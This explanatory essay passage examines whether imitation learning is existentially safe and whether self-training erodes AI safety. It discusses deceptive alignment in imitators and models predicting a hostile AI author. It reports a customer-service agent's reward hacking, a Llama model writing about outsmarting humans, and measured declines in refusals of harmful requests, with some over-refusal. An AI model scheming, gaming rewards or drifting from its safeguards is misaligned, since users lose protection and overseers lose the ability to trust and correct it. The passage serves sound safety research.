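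The same weights might do both the imitating and the scheming. Cohen and Hutter expect the scheming to fade in that case too, just as a network that could name the artist of a song would lose the skill after long training on pictures alone. They admit that this reply depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. It also doesn't establish how quickly the scheming would fade. If the scheming barely affected the predictions, training might end before removing it. The two replies make deceptive alignment look unlikely in a pure imitator, but they don't rule it out.

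### People may never have had the chance

Another objection concerns Cohen and Hutter's starting point. When Vasco Grilo (2024) shared a draft of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who agreed with the conclusion called the reasoning weak. The commenter argued that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we can't infer from history what people, or a faithful imitation of them, would do if they had a workable plan.

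Another participant answered that most people lose interest in wealth and power beyond a certain point, so someone who received $10 million would sooner invest it than risk it for $10 trillion. The participant added that people tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would too. The commenter replied that people gain power slowly because they can't do it faster, and expected at least one person in ten to take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it. Both were guessing, but the commenter is right that the historical record can't settle the matter.

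The objection weakens the claim about extinction less. Even ambitious people rarely want everyone, including their own families, to die. But a system that imitated an ambitious person might seize power and keep everyone alive, which would still be a disaster for the people it ruled.

The commenter thought imitators were safe mainly because they wouldn't be very powerful, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they would be so limited. An imitator learns from almost everything people have written, so it can plan with more knowledge than any one person has. It also works faster, can write its own tools, and can be copied. In a made-up example, 10,000 copies running at 50 times human speed would do 500,000 years of human work in a year. Together they might be able to carry out plans that no one person could.

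Training can't check whether an imitation of a person would still act well when run faster or in thousands of copies. It compares the system's next action with a person's in situations that people have been in, and nobody has directed 10,000 copies of themselves. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* treats the speed as an advantage, because a faithful simulation of a trusted person, run faster, could become a superhuman safety researcher. That would be an advantage only if the person's good judgement held up under those conditions.

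### Predicting text is different from imitating a careful person

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about a system that imitates people. Pretraining instead teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, whatever its source. Some of that text comes from careful people, some is fiction or fraud, and some is tables and computer output that nobody composed.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, shows that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The person who wrote it only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the primes. Similarly, a model has to predict the result of an experiment that the scientist writing it up has already seen.

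Yudkowsky infers that a model which got good at predicting human text would probably not think as people do. He compares it to an actress who can perform someone's mistakes without being prone to them. Commenters objected that you can't tell from a task's difficulty how a system trained on it will think. That objection is reasonable, and Cohen and Hutter's argument is about what a system does, however it thinks. But if a model produces human-like text by inhuman means, its resemblance to people in familiar situations is weaker evidence that it will resemble them in unfamiliar ones.

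The mixture of sources also weakens one of the two observations behind the argument. The observation about control still holds, because none of the sources, including novelists, fraudsters and computer logs, has taken over the world. The observation about extinction is less secure, because many fictional machines are willing to wipe out humanity, and tables of data don't reflect any preference about human survival.

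A model copies different sources depending on the text that comes before. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using this to have models predict people who are safe. They note that a model can also predict people who are not in its data and would exist only under some stated condition. Given the title page of a research paper dated 2040, for example, it would have to write as the paper's author might. They think this could be as safe as imitation and more capable. But there is no record of such a person to check the model's predictions against during training.

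### What the argument covers

Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator is unlikely to take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. A perfect imitator could still be easy to misuse, since some people know how to make poisons and would explain it to a stranger. It could also be poorly aligned, because people lie to their employers and cut corners.

The argument also applies only to pure imitators, and developers' leading models are no longer trained only to predict text. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives GPT-2 as an early example of a model trained only that way. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) classify all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents trained to stay close to a predictive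 model. Cohen and Hutter see long-term planning agents, including those that learn from rewards, as a serious threat. They want regulators to restrict these agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

Synthetic data moves pretraining itself further from imitating only people. A system that predicts such data perfectly is imitating the model that wrote it, and we can't be sure how that model would behave just because no person has taken over the world.

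## Can a system trained on human data go beyond what people have done?

Developers have already trained systems that do things no person had done. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had settled questions in mathematics and computer science that specialists had studied for decades. These results don't refute the strict form of Byrnes's premise that imitation can't take a system far past human data, because leading models learn from rewards as well as from human writing. He is also thinking of something harder than answering questions people have already asked.

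### The sealed-box test

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes writes that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data. In the discussion below *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he describes a harder version of this test for language models. They are left in a sealed world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and they pass if they have built new sciences and technologies by the end. He thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them.

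The models would need somewhere to store what they learned. They could write textbooks for each new field and keep them in the context window, the text a model can process at once. Byrnes doubts this would work, because models handle large bodies of interlocking ideas poorly when those ideas are unlike anything in their weights. The alternative is to update the weights. He claims that any rule for choosing the updates that works for centuries without outside help must be "grounded in consequentialism", meaning that it selects by results. If he is right, a box that produced new sciences would either contain ruthless agents from the start or create them along the way.

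Byrnes's own account of human progress makes that last step less certain. He divides progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. People select partly by experiment and partly by discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits what they already know. Mathematicians built modern mathematics largely by discernment, long before software could check proofs. Byrnes accepts that language models have some discernment too, since a chatbot can usually give a decent opinion on whether an idea makes sense. At the time of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, he thought language models mainly lacked a way to accumulate the ideas they had selected. A chatbot keeps a correction only until the conversation ends, whereas a person can permanently drop a belief they see is wrong.

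If human judgment can select ideas for centuries without making mathematicians ruthless, a good enough copy of it might do the same. One commenter argued that since people invented writing, perfect imitators of people would invent it too, and if a box full of models invented nothing, they would just be poor imitators. The commenter also imagined competent adults who could write but could remember only the last hour. By taking notes obsessively, they might still invent a great deal. They would be pursuing goals, but with ordinary human social instincts.

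Byrnes replied that records of people learning don't teach a model how to learn. He imagines a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who each spend a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. He expects the model to learn category theory, along with the usual beginners' mistakes, but not the general process of making sense of an unfamiliar subject. In his view, it could imitate a person before or after a month of study, but it couldn't imitate the learning in between on a topic missing from its data. Someone could test this prediction, but Byrnes doesn't offer an experiment to support it.

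### Adding open-ended learning to an imitator

Byrnes used the same distinction to argue against a writer who hoped to build a safe system on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion that imitators are probably safe. He argued that pure imitation causes a "horrific" loss of ability, because an imitation of a person doesn't keep learning as the person does. Developers could avoid this loss by adding some way for the imitator to keep learning, but Cohen and Hutter's argument would then no longer apply, because the system would be trained only partly by imitation.

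His example is the game Pac-Man. Developers first train a program to imitate players who are all very kind to the ghosts, then improve it with reinforcement learning, using the game score as the reward. Eating ghosts earns points, and nothing in the later training preserves the kindness, so the program soon stops being kind to them.

The other writer proposed avoiding the dilemma by using only imitation, with better algorithms that copy people over much longer periods, including how they learn. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. In it, developers stop AlphaZero's training at a rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and train a second model on records of how AlphaZero improved from zero to 2,500. Byrnes feels strongly that the second model couldn't continue the improvement to 3,500, far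 above any person, with no further changes to its weights.

The writer first agreed, but later said that a future imitation learner could do it if it had AlphaZero's chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero did. Such a system would select moves by their results, as Byrnes says it must, but it would have learned to do so by copying humans. The question that matters for safety is whether a system that copied human learning in this way would also copy human restraint. Nobody has built one, so the dilemma is a good objection to adding reward training to an imitator but a weaker one to imitation over long periods.

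### How a model can exceed its data

Developers can take a model beyond the examples it learned from by having it practice, as the K2 Team did with hard problems. The model searches for answers better than its usual ones, a check picks out the good ones, and training reinforces them.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts (the numbers here are invented). If it makes 500 attempts at one problem, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once. The developers check the attempts and train the model on the correct ones, and it now succeeds once in 10 attempts. It may also solve a harder kind of problem once in 100 attempts, up from once in 10,000, and the developers can then repeat the process on those problems. The model improves because the developers used computing power to search for solutions and because the check added information that the model's ordinary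 answers didn't contain.

The search can take place inside a language model. Gwern Branwen described how one could teach itself the board game Go. The model writes out a position as a few hundred tokens, with an estimate of the value of each point. It then writes out the positions that would follow from the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each, and uses them to correct its first estimates. Training the model to predict the corrected version improves its play, and it can repeat the process indefinitely. Byrnes had no particular objection to this design, but said the safety of such a system also depends on the process that updates its weights.

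The quality of the training examples depends on how often the check passes wrong answers. If it passes 2% of them, 500 attempts at the first problem produce about 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones that pass, so only a third of the training examples are right. For the harder problem, 50,000 attempts produce 5 right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones that pass, so 99.5% of the examples are wrong. A check that is good enough for problems a model can often solve may therefore be useless for those it almost never solves, which are the ones it must solve to go beyond what people have done. Even with a sound check, repeated rounds of training may change how safely the model behaves.

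Chess has a perfect check, because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics has one when a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, because software can verify every step. Byrnes points out that moral philosophy, macroeconomics, military strategy, law and running a business have no such check. Developers can hope that what a model learns from checkable problems carries over to these fields, and he accepts that this had happened to some extent in science and mathematics.

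Delayed results are another obstacle. If a company fails after three years, it is hard to tell which of its thousands of decisions were to blame. A chess program has the same difficulty with a lost game, but it can play millions more until the effect of each kind of move becomes clear. Nobody can run a company a million times, and a simulation of one would be only as accurate as its model of the customers.

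### The case that most skills can't be practised in a data centre

Building on these limits, Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) disputes the common forecast that once AI can do AI research, models shut in a data centre will quickly improve themselves until they surpass people at everything. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that the data for practising most things doesn't exist. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He expects an isolated AI to keep getting better at its own tests without getting much better at anything else.

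Reed argues that for most tasks, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. Programming is the main exception, since the code people publish is the work itself. He writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", a round of investment in a young company. A model can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion and still play it badly, because it learned to produce advice that looks good. Reed compares this with training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Algorithms that learn more from each example wouldn't help much for tasks that have no examples.

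Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers or models that build a simulation need to know what success looks like. He cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions an automatic grader accepts on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software. A check for political skill would presumably be even less reliable than one for code. Some data also doesn't exist until people act. A company learns whether customers want its product by selling it, and Reed argues that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't work out preferences that nobody has yet revealed. He thinks the same problem would prevent models from perfecting an algorithm for learning on the job, since they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on.

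Reed concludes that superintelligence, though not impossible, will need slow and expensive practice in the real economy. He warns readers that he makes "bombastic claims", often flippantly. He grants that developers might supply the missing practice themselves, for instance by building factories and recording the workers. One commenter objected that a model's ability to handle new tasks may jump once training passes some threshold, and that industries where AI is easy to introduce might provide enough data to reach it.

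The weakest part of Reed's case is the assumption that skills won't transfer. He infers it mainly from the effort developers put into training models on one kind of task at a time, but they could be doing that because it is the quickest way to sell a product. His argument about missing data is stronger. If he is right, human data limits most skills only until models practise in the world and learn from the results. That would take longer and happen in public view, which he considers great news, but Byrnes expects this kind of training to make a system ruthless.

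### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Going past human data should be easiest in mathematics, because the work is text and software can check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results from one internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns long lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. It states that even if some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that most experts believe have none.

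In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the release. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the AI's paper almost unreadable, and told him that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" through a strange recursive construction. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist. OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean. By Aaronson's account, the model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved about a tenth of them, using around three hours of heavy computing per solution.

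The release also illustrates the value of a reliable check. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counts 722 manuscripts and reports that OpenAI withdrew three, all from a group without Lean proofs.

A day earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, had refuted two conjectures about how fast computers can solve basic problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had conjectured that no method could lower either exponent, and had used this to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new methods take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a list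 of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring the method's overhead, but any reduction in the exponent was enough to refute the conjecture.

An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic schemes whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found the algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens (very roughly 12 million words) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Anthropic had the main results checked in Lean only after the two had finished the paper, so that check can't have guided the search, and the model had to judge for itself which ideas were worth pursuing.

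These results refute the simple claim that a system trained on human data can't do what no person has done. They also raise doubts about Byrnes's picture of language models. He agreed in February 2026 that the models could go a small step beyond what people had done, as experts do, but an unfamiliar construction that settles a famous conjecture looks like more than a small step. If these models get nearly all their skill from imitation, as he estimated, then imitation can take them further than he supposed. If the later training made these results possible, then goal-directed learning already contributes a great deal to systems that he agrees mostly behave well. The companies haven't published enough about how they trained these models to show which is true.

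But neither result passes the sealed-box test. People chose the 4,000 problems and had spent decades developing the concepts used to state them. Claude's algorithm modifies a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used known conversions between problems to turn Claude's algorithm into faster solutions for 3SUM and shortest paths. They had already tried similar approaches, starting from different formulas, without success. The models in the sealed box would have to choose their own questions, invent new concepts and build on them for centuries, including in fields that have no proof checker. A session of 16 million tokens is a long time to work unaided, but it is closer in scale to one researcher's project than to the history of a science.

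### Who would have written it?

A model could also go past human data by predicting text from a more capable author than any in its data. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the world whose only access to the world is the text that developers collect. The model takes a prompt as an observation, infers what state of the world would most likely have produced it, and predicts what comes next. They compare this inference to learning that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, which tells you that the treasure is already there.

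Prompts that call for work no person could do create a problem. A model asked to continue a brilliant research paper from the future may infer that an AI wrote it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 1% chance that a paper's author is an AI, and that work of this quality is 1,000 times as likely to come from an AI as from a person. The odds of an AI author then rise from 1:99 to about 10:1, or 91%. If the model also assigns a 10% chance that such an AI is hostile to people, it has a 9% chance of writing what a hostile AI would write. It could do this without being hostile or superintelligent itself, much as a person could try to imitate a malicious machine. Hubinger and colleagues think nobody should trust the output, whether the model is hostile or only imitating a hostile AI.

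Their remedy is to prompt the model to predict safe people, but a prompt can only show the model text, not establish facts about the world. An AI could also have written a line saying that a human expert wrote the paper. Information about where a text came from, such as its web address, helps, but someone could fake that too. They still consider careful prompting the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work from such models. When a model reasons through many steps, its user also has to trust whichever reasoner it is predicting at each step.

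The danger depends on what people use the output for. If the model proves a theorem in Lean, it hardly matters whose reasoning it was predicting, because Lean checks every step. If it proposes a drug or a plan for controlling a more powerful AI, there may be no such check, and a proposal from a hostile author could look just like a good one.

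## Does training on self-generated data wear away safety?

A proof checker or a set of software tests can keep a model's answers correct while it trains on its own attempts, but neither checks whether the model still refuses to write a computer virus. Several studies since 2025 have measured how refusals and other safe behaviour change as systems learn from their own output. They found a decline in almost every case, and one group argues that the decline is unavoidable in a sealed system.

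### How Absolute Zero works

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model invented its own programming exercises and learned from solving them.

The same model takes two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. As the solver, it has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether the solver is right, so nobody has to write an answer key. The computer throws out programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

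The proposer gets the highest reward for exercises that the solver can only just solve. The solver attempts each exercise several times. If a share s of the attempts succeed, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that it is zero when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, for example, one success gives a reward of 0.875 and seven give 0.125. As the solver improves, exercises that used to bring high rewards become easy, which pushes the proposer towards harder ones.

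The main results come from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. The version specialised in code improved its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. Its combined average of 50.4 beat the 48.6 of the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected. Three of the comparison models, all trained on human mathematics problems, did better at mathematics, averaging 41.6 to 45.8, but had lower combined averages. Larger models gained more from the method, with the combined average rising by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights and by 13.2 for the one with 14 billion.

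The "zero" in the name refers only to the self-training stage. The models had already learned from a great deal of human text, and the self-training began with a single example, a program that returns its input. The results show that a model can set its own curriculum, but not that it can go beyond what people can do.

The team also trained a Llama model from Meta, with 8 billion weights, and noticed several odd passages in its written reasoning. In one, the model stated that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that systems like theirs still need human oversight. The passage is weak evidence of a dangerous aim. The method rewards the proposer for exercises that the solver usually fails, so talk of outsmarting machines may reflect that role. The team did not report how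 many such passages they saw, or whether the model wrote anything similar before the training.

### What happened to the models' refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the change in safety by comparing each of four Qwen models released by the Absolute Zero team with the model it started from. They sent every model harmful requests from three standard collections, HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000). Another model judged the replies, and the safe rate is the share that it did not count as unsafe. The two coding models also received 160 requests for malicious software from RedCode-Gen, and their score is the share they refused.

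| Model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

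All 14 scores fell. The declines on HarmBench were between 18 and 31 requests out of 400, so chance could explain part of any one of them, but it can't plausibly explain a fall on every test for every model. Refusals of malicious coding requests fell far more. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards.

Shao and colleagues also ran self-training themselves for 200 steps on the two smaller models, repeating the HarmBench test every 10 steps. The safe rate fell during training, and they describe the loss as cumulative. They plotted the trend as a smoothed curve, which supports a gradual decline overall but would hide brief jumps or recoveries.

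Absolute Zero starts from models that have not had the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations, and about a third of their replies on HarmBench were unsafe from the outset, so they had little safety to lose. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of change than of what would happen to a commercial chatbot. The tests also measure only safety against misuse, not whether a model has acquired aims of its own, which is what worries Byrnes.

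A different kind of self-training had a similar effect. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, practises on exercises that a second component adjusts to its current ability. On a test of risky computer tasks, it completed 39.5% of the unsafe actions before this training and 55.3% after. It also stopped avoiding fraudulent websites that it had previously recognised.

### Is self-generation to blame?

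Shao and colleagues looked through the data from Absolute Zero and found only harmless coding tasks, so the models had not learned to misbehave from harmful examples.

They then tested whether the rewards were responsible. They collected all the exercises that the smaller coding model had solved correctly and used them for ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the original model, with no rewards. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a drop of about 18 points, compared with a drop of 7 points, to 63.5%, after the reward-based version. Reward-based training is therefore not necessarily more damaging than training a model to copy its own correct answers, at least where refusals are concerned.

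The comparison can't show whether self-generated exercises are worse than others, because both versions trained on them. Testing that would take a third version, trained for just as long on coding problems that people wrote. Earlier research, which Shao and colleagues cite, found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The usual explanation is that safety training changes a model only superficially, so later training on something else overwrites it. The losses therefore most likely come from further training without safety examples. Self-generation makes such training more likely, because a system that sets its own exercises can train on them alone for a long time.

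If that is right, adding safety examples should help, and it did. After the smaller general model finished self-training, Shao and colleagues gave it 1,000 pairs of replies, each teaching it to prefer a safe answer. Its safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. They call this insufficient, but the remaining gap is five replies out of 400, which could easily be chance. They tried the repair on only one model and did not report whether it made the model less capable. They also object that the repair needs people and outside data, so the system no longer improves by itself. That matters to someone who wants a fully independent system, but a developer who only wants a capable and safe one could accept it.

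### Agents that become less safe without any training

An agent can also learn by keeping notes. It writes down what worked, and a program adds the relevant notes to its instructions for the next task. The model's weights stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from what the model reads.

Shao and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with a much larger model, the 480-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder. Over three rounds, it worked on 50 real software problems and summarised its strategies. With those summaries in its instructions, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious software, down from 99.4%, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The summaries also raised the share of software problems it solved from 46% to 60%. Telling it to treat the summaries as reference material and decide for itself brought refusals back up to 66.9%, and it still solved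 60% of the problems.

Safety can decline suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, an example of reward hacking. Its rate of unsafe responses jumped soon afterwards.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in seven models. The agents took notes only on harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated home, and then faced harmful requests. These requests succeeded more often for every model on all three tests. On a web-browsing test, their success rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

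Long instructions can confuse a model whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with general instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web requests with the notes and 38% with the general instructions, almost the same as with neither, so the content of the notes was responsible for the increase. In the cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, most of the notes explained how to get something done. Notes recorded only from successes don't tell an agent when to stop.

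Zhao and colleagues then added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience. Notes on carrying out those tasks made the agents less safe. Notes on refusing them kept the agents safer, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) and completed fewer ordinary tasks. They call this a "fundamental safety-utility trade-off". Their experiments show the trade-off for agents that store and retrieve notes in this way. They did not test, for example, whether better retrieval would bring up a refusal only when a new request resembled the old harmful one.

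*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests for subtler failures, using 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. In the early tasks, ordinary feedback encourages the agent to rewrite its instructions, memory or tools. In the later tasks, the habits it has picked up could do harm. For example, an agent that has learned to be thorough might tell someone more than they need to know about how to get into a building. Every later task has a safe solution. The self-changing agents completed more of the later tasks than unchanged copies did in all but one comparison. However, they failed safety tests that the copies passed.

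The failure rates don't indicate how often this would happen in normal use, because Das and colleagues searched for failures, rewriting the tasks up to five times to find versions where the changed agent failed and the unchanged one didn't. Their results do show that harmless requests can lead an agent into harmful habits without any attacker. They also found that the agents' written reasoning differed when this happened, and a monitor that read it prevented unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

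### Getting safety back

If an agent can introduce faults while improving itself, the system needs a way to notice and remove them. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why faults persist even after tests expose them. They had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that decide whether an action is allowed, to make the programs cheaper to run or easier to maintain.

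The original program checks permission before every action. A version that uses less compute might store the result and check again only when the user's access token changes. This version passes every test. If the service then introduces delegated permission, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token, the new version keeps acting after permission is withdrawn, while the original still works correctly.

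In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program even though its archive contained a correct one. It ranked programs by scores from before the change, when the unsafe program had scored well. When Zhang and colleagues updated the scores with current tests, all 48 runs ended with correct programs on the main tests. Three were still unsafe on a separate set of tests that combined events in new ways.

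The rule for rejecting changes was also faulty. When the current program and all the proposed replacements failed, the system kept running the current program, even though it had just found that program to be unsafe. Going back to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pausing if none does, avoids this. In the main study, systems with full testing, with or without the ability to go back, ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of the tests.

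In this clear case of self-improvement, the program kept its gains and stayed safe. This was possible because safety had an exact definition that a test could check, namely that the program did not act without permission. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is honest, and even here the main tests missed a few faults.

### The self-evolution trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that outside correction is indispensable. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. They claim that no society of agents can have all three of these properties:

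- **Continuous self-evolution.** The agents keep improving by learning from their own interactions.
- **Complete isolation.** They receive no human labels or other outside intervention.
- **Safety invariance.** They remain aligned with human values throughout.

They call this the self-evolution trilemma and support it with a mathematical argument. Let z be any text the agents might produce, and let Pₜ(z) be the probability that the agents together produce it in round t. Another set of probabilities, π\*(z), represents human safety standards by describing how often an ideally safe system would produce each text. Nobody can write π\* down, but it serves as a standard for comparison. Nearly all of π\*'s probability lies on a set of safe texts, S.

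The gap between a safe system's probability of producing each text z, π\*(z), and the agents' probability, Pₜ(z), is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(π\*‖Pₜ) = Σ π\*(z) log(π\*(z)/Pₜ(z)), summed over all texts. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows when the agents rarely produce texts that a safe system would produce often.

In each round, the agents generate N texts, possibly filter them by a rule of their own, and adjust their weights to make the remaining texts as probable as possible. Write Θₜ for all the agents' weights in round t, and Dₜ for the texts they train on. Isolation means that once we know Θₜ, knowing π\* as well would tell us nothing more about Θₜ₊₁. The result is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends only on the one before:

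π\* → Θ₀ → D₁ → Θ₁ → D₂ → Θ₂ → …

Human values shaped the starting weights, Θ₀, and have no direct influence after that. A theorem called the data processing inequality therefore implies that further training can't add information about those values, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't restore a detail that the first copy lost. In symbols, I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ), where π\* represents human values, Θₜ is the weights after t rounds of training, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

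Behaviour that the agents rarely produce may be missing from the training data. If a behaviour has probability p in each text, it is missing from all N texts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If the agents generate 10,000 texts in each round, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is missing from about 37% of rounds, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from about one round in 22,000. When a behaviour is missing, nothing in that round's training data directly maintains it.

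Wang and colleagues then assume that the missing behaviour fades if nothing similar to it appears in the round either. Its expected probability in the next round is then at most (1 − η) times its present value, plus a remainder, where η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.2 and the remainder is negligible, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 falls to 1 in 12,500 after such a round. The chance that it is missing from the next round rises from 37% to 45%, so one absence makes another more likely. The lost probability must go either to unsafe texts or to a narrower range of safe ones, and both increase the distance from π\*.

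### Does the proof hold?

The inequality shows only that information about safety can't grow. The information could stay the same, so the inequality doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' claim that it inevitably decays. For example, if a system keeps an untouched copy of its original model alongside the one it is training, the system as a whole never loses any of the information it started with, even without outside intervention.

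Mutual information also doesn't directly measure good behaviour. A system that always did the opposite of what people wanted would contain a great deal of information about what they wanted. A system could also get better at using the information it already has. AlphaZero learned nothing new about the rules of chess by playing itself, but it became much better at chess. The inequality doesn't rule out agents similarly getting better at applying the standards they started with.

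The inequality also has a technical problem. Wang and colleagues define π\* as a single fixed standard, and the mutual information between anything and a quantity that can't vary is zero, so the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. It is informative only if the standard could have been different. Suppose a coin toss chooses between two standards and developers train the starting model to follow the chosen one. The model then contains up to one bit of information about the toss, and isolated training can't increase that amount. But this tells us little about whether a model trained to follow one standard will drift away from it.

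The prediction of decline therefore depends mostly on the assumption that missing behaviour fades, which the paper doesn't derive. The assumption covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing, and training can strengthen the behaviour in the other rounds. The simplest possible learner copies the frequencies in its data exactly. With 10,000 samples per round, a behaviour at 1 in 10,000 is missing from 37% of rounds and appears 1.58 times on average in the other 63%. The average over all rounds is still one, so the behaviour's expected frequency doesn't fall. But this learner can't recover a behaviour it has lost, so many rare behaviours would eventually vanish while a few became common.

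If training on a finite sample removes a refusal that appears once in 10,000 texts, it should also remove a betrayal that is just as rare. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect safe behaviour to disappear faster than harmful behaviour.

The formal result is also weaker than the claim that the three properties can't coexist. It assumes that some important safe behaviour has already become rare, and the conclusion is that isolated training "typically" makes the system less safe. That tendency is plausible, but it allows exceptions.

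A more modest version of the argument fits the evidence well. Absolute Zero trains only on coding exercises, so no round includes refusals of harmful requests, however many samples it takes. The model's refusals did weaken, although it kept most of its safe replies on the general tests. Wang and colleagues' proof doesn't strictly cover Absolute Zero, which uses rewards and runs its code on an outside program. But ability and safety moved in opposite directions because that program corrected the model's coding mistakes in every round, while nothing corrected its replies to harmful requests.

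### The Qwen3 experiments and the proposed remedies

Wang and colleagues also ran experiments with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, over 20 rounds. In one system, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a shared memory. After each round, the team tried to get harmful replies to 50 requests, using an automated search for text that breaks a model's refusals. They also tested truthfulness with 817 questions.

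The reinforcement learning system became steadily easier to break, and the average harmfulness of its replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. It also became less truthful. The system with shared memory lost its resistance to attack more slowly but lost its truthfulness faster, possibly because the summaries repeated and spread the agents' mistakes.

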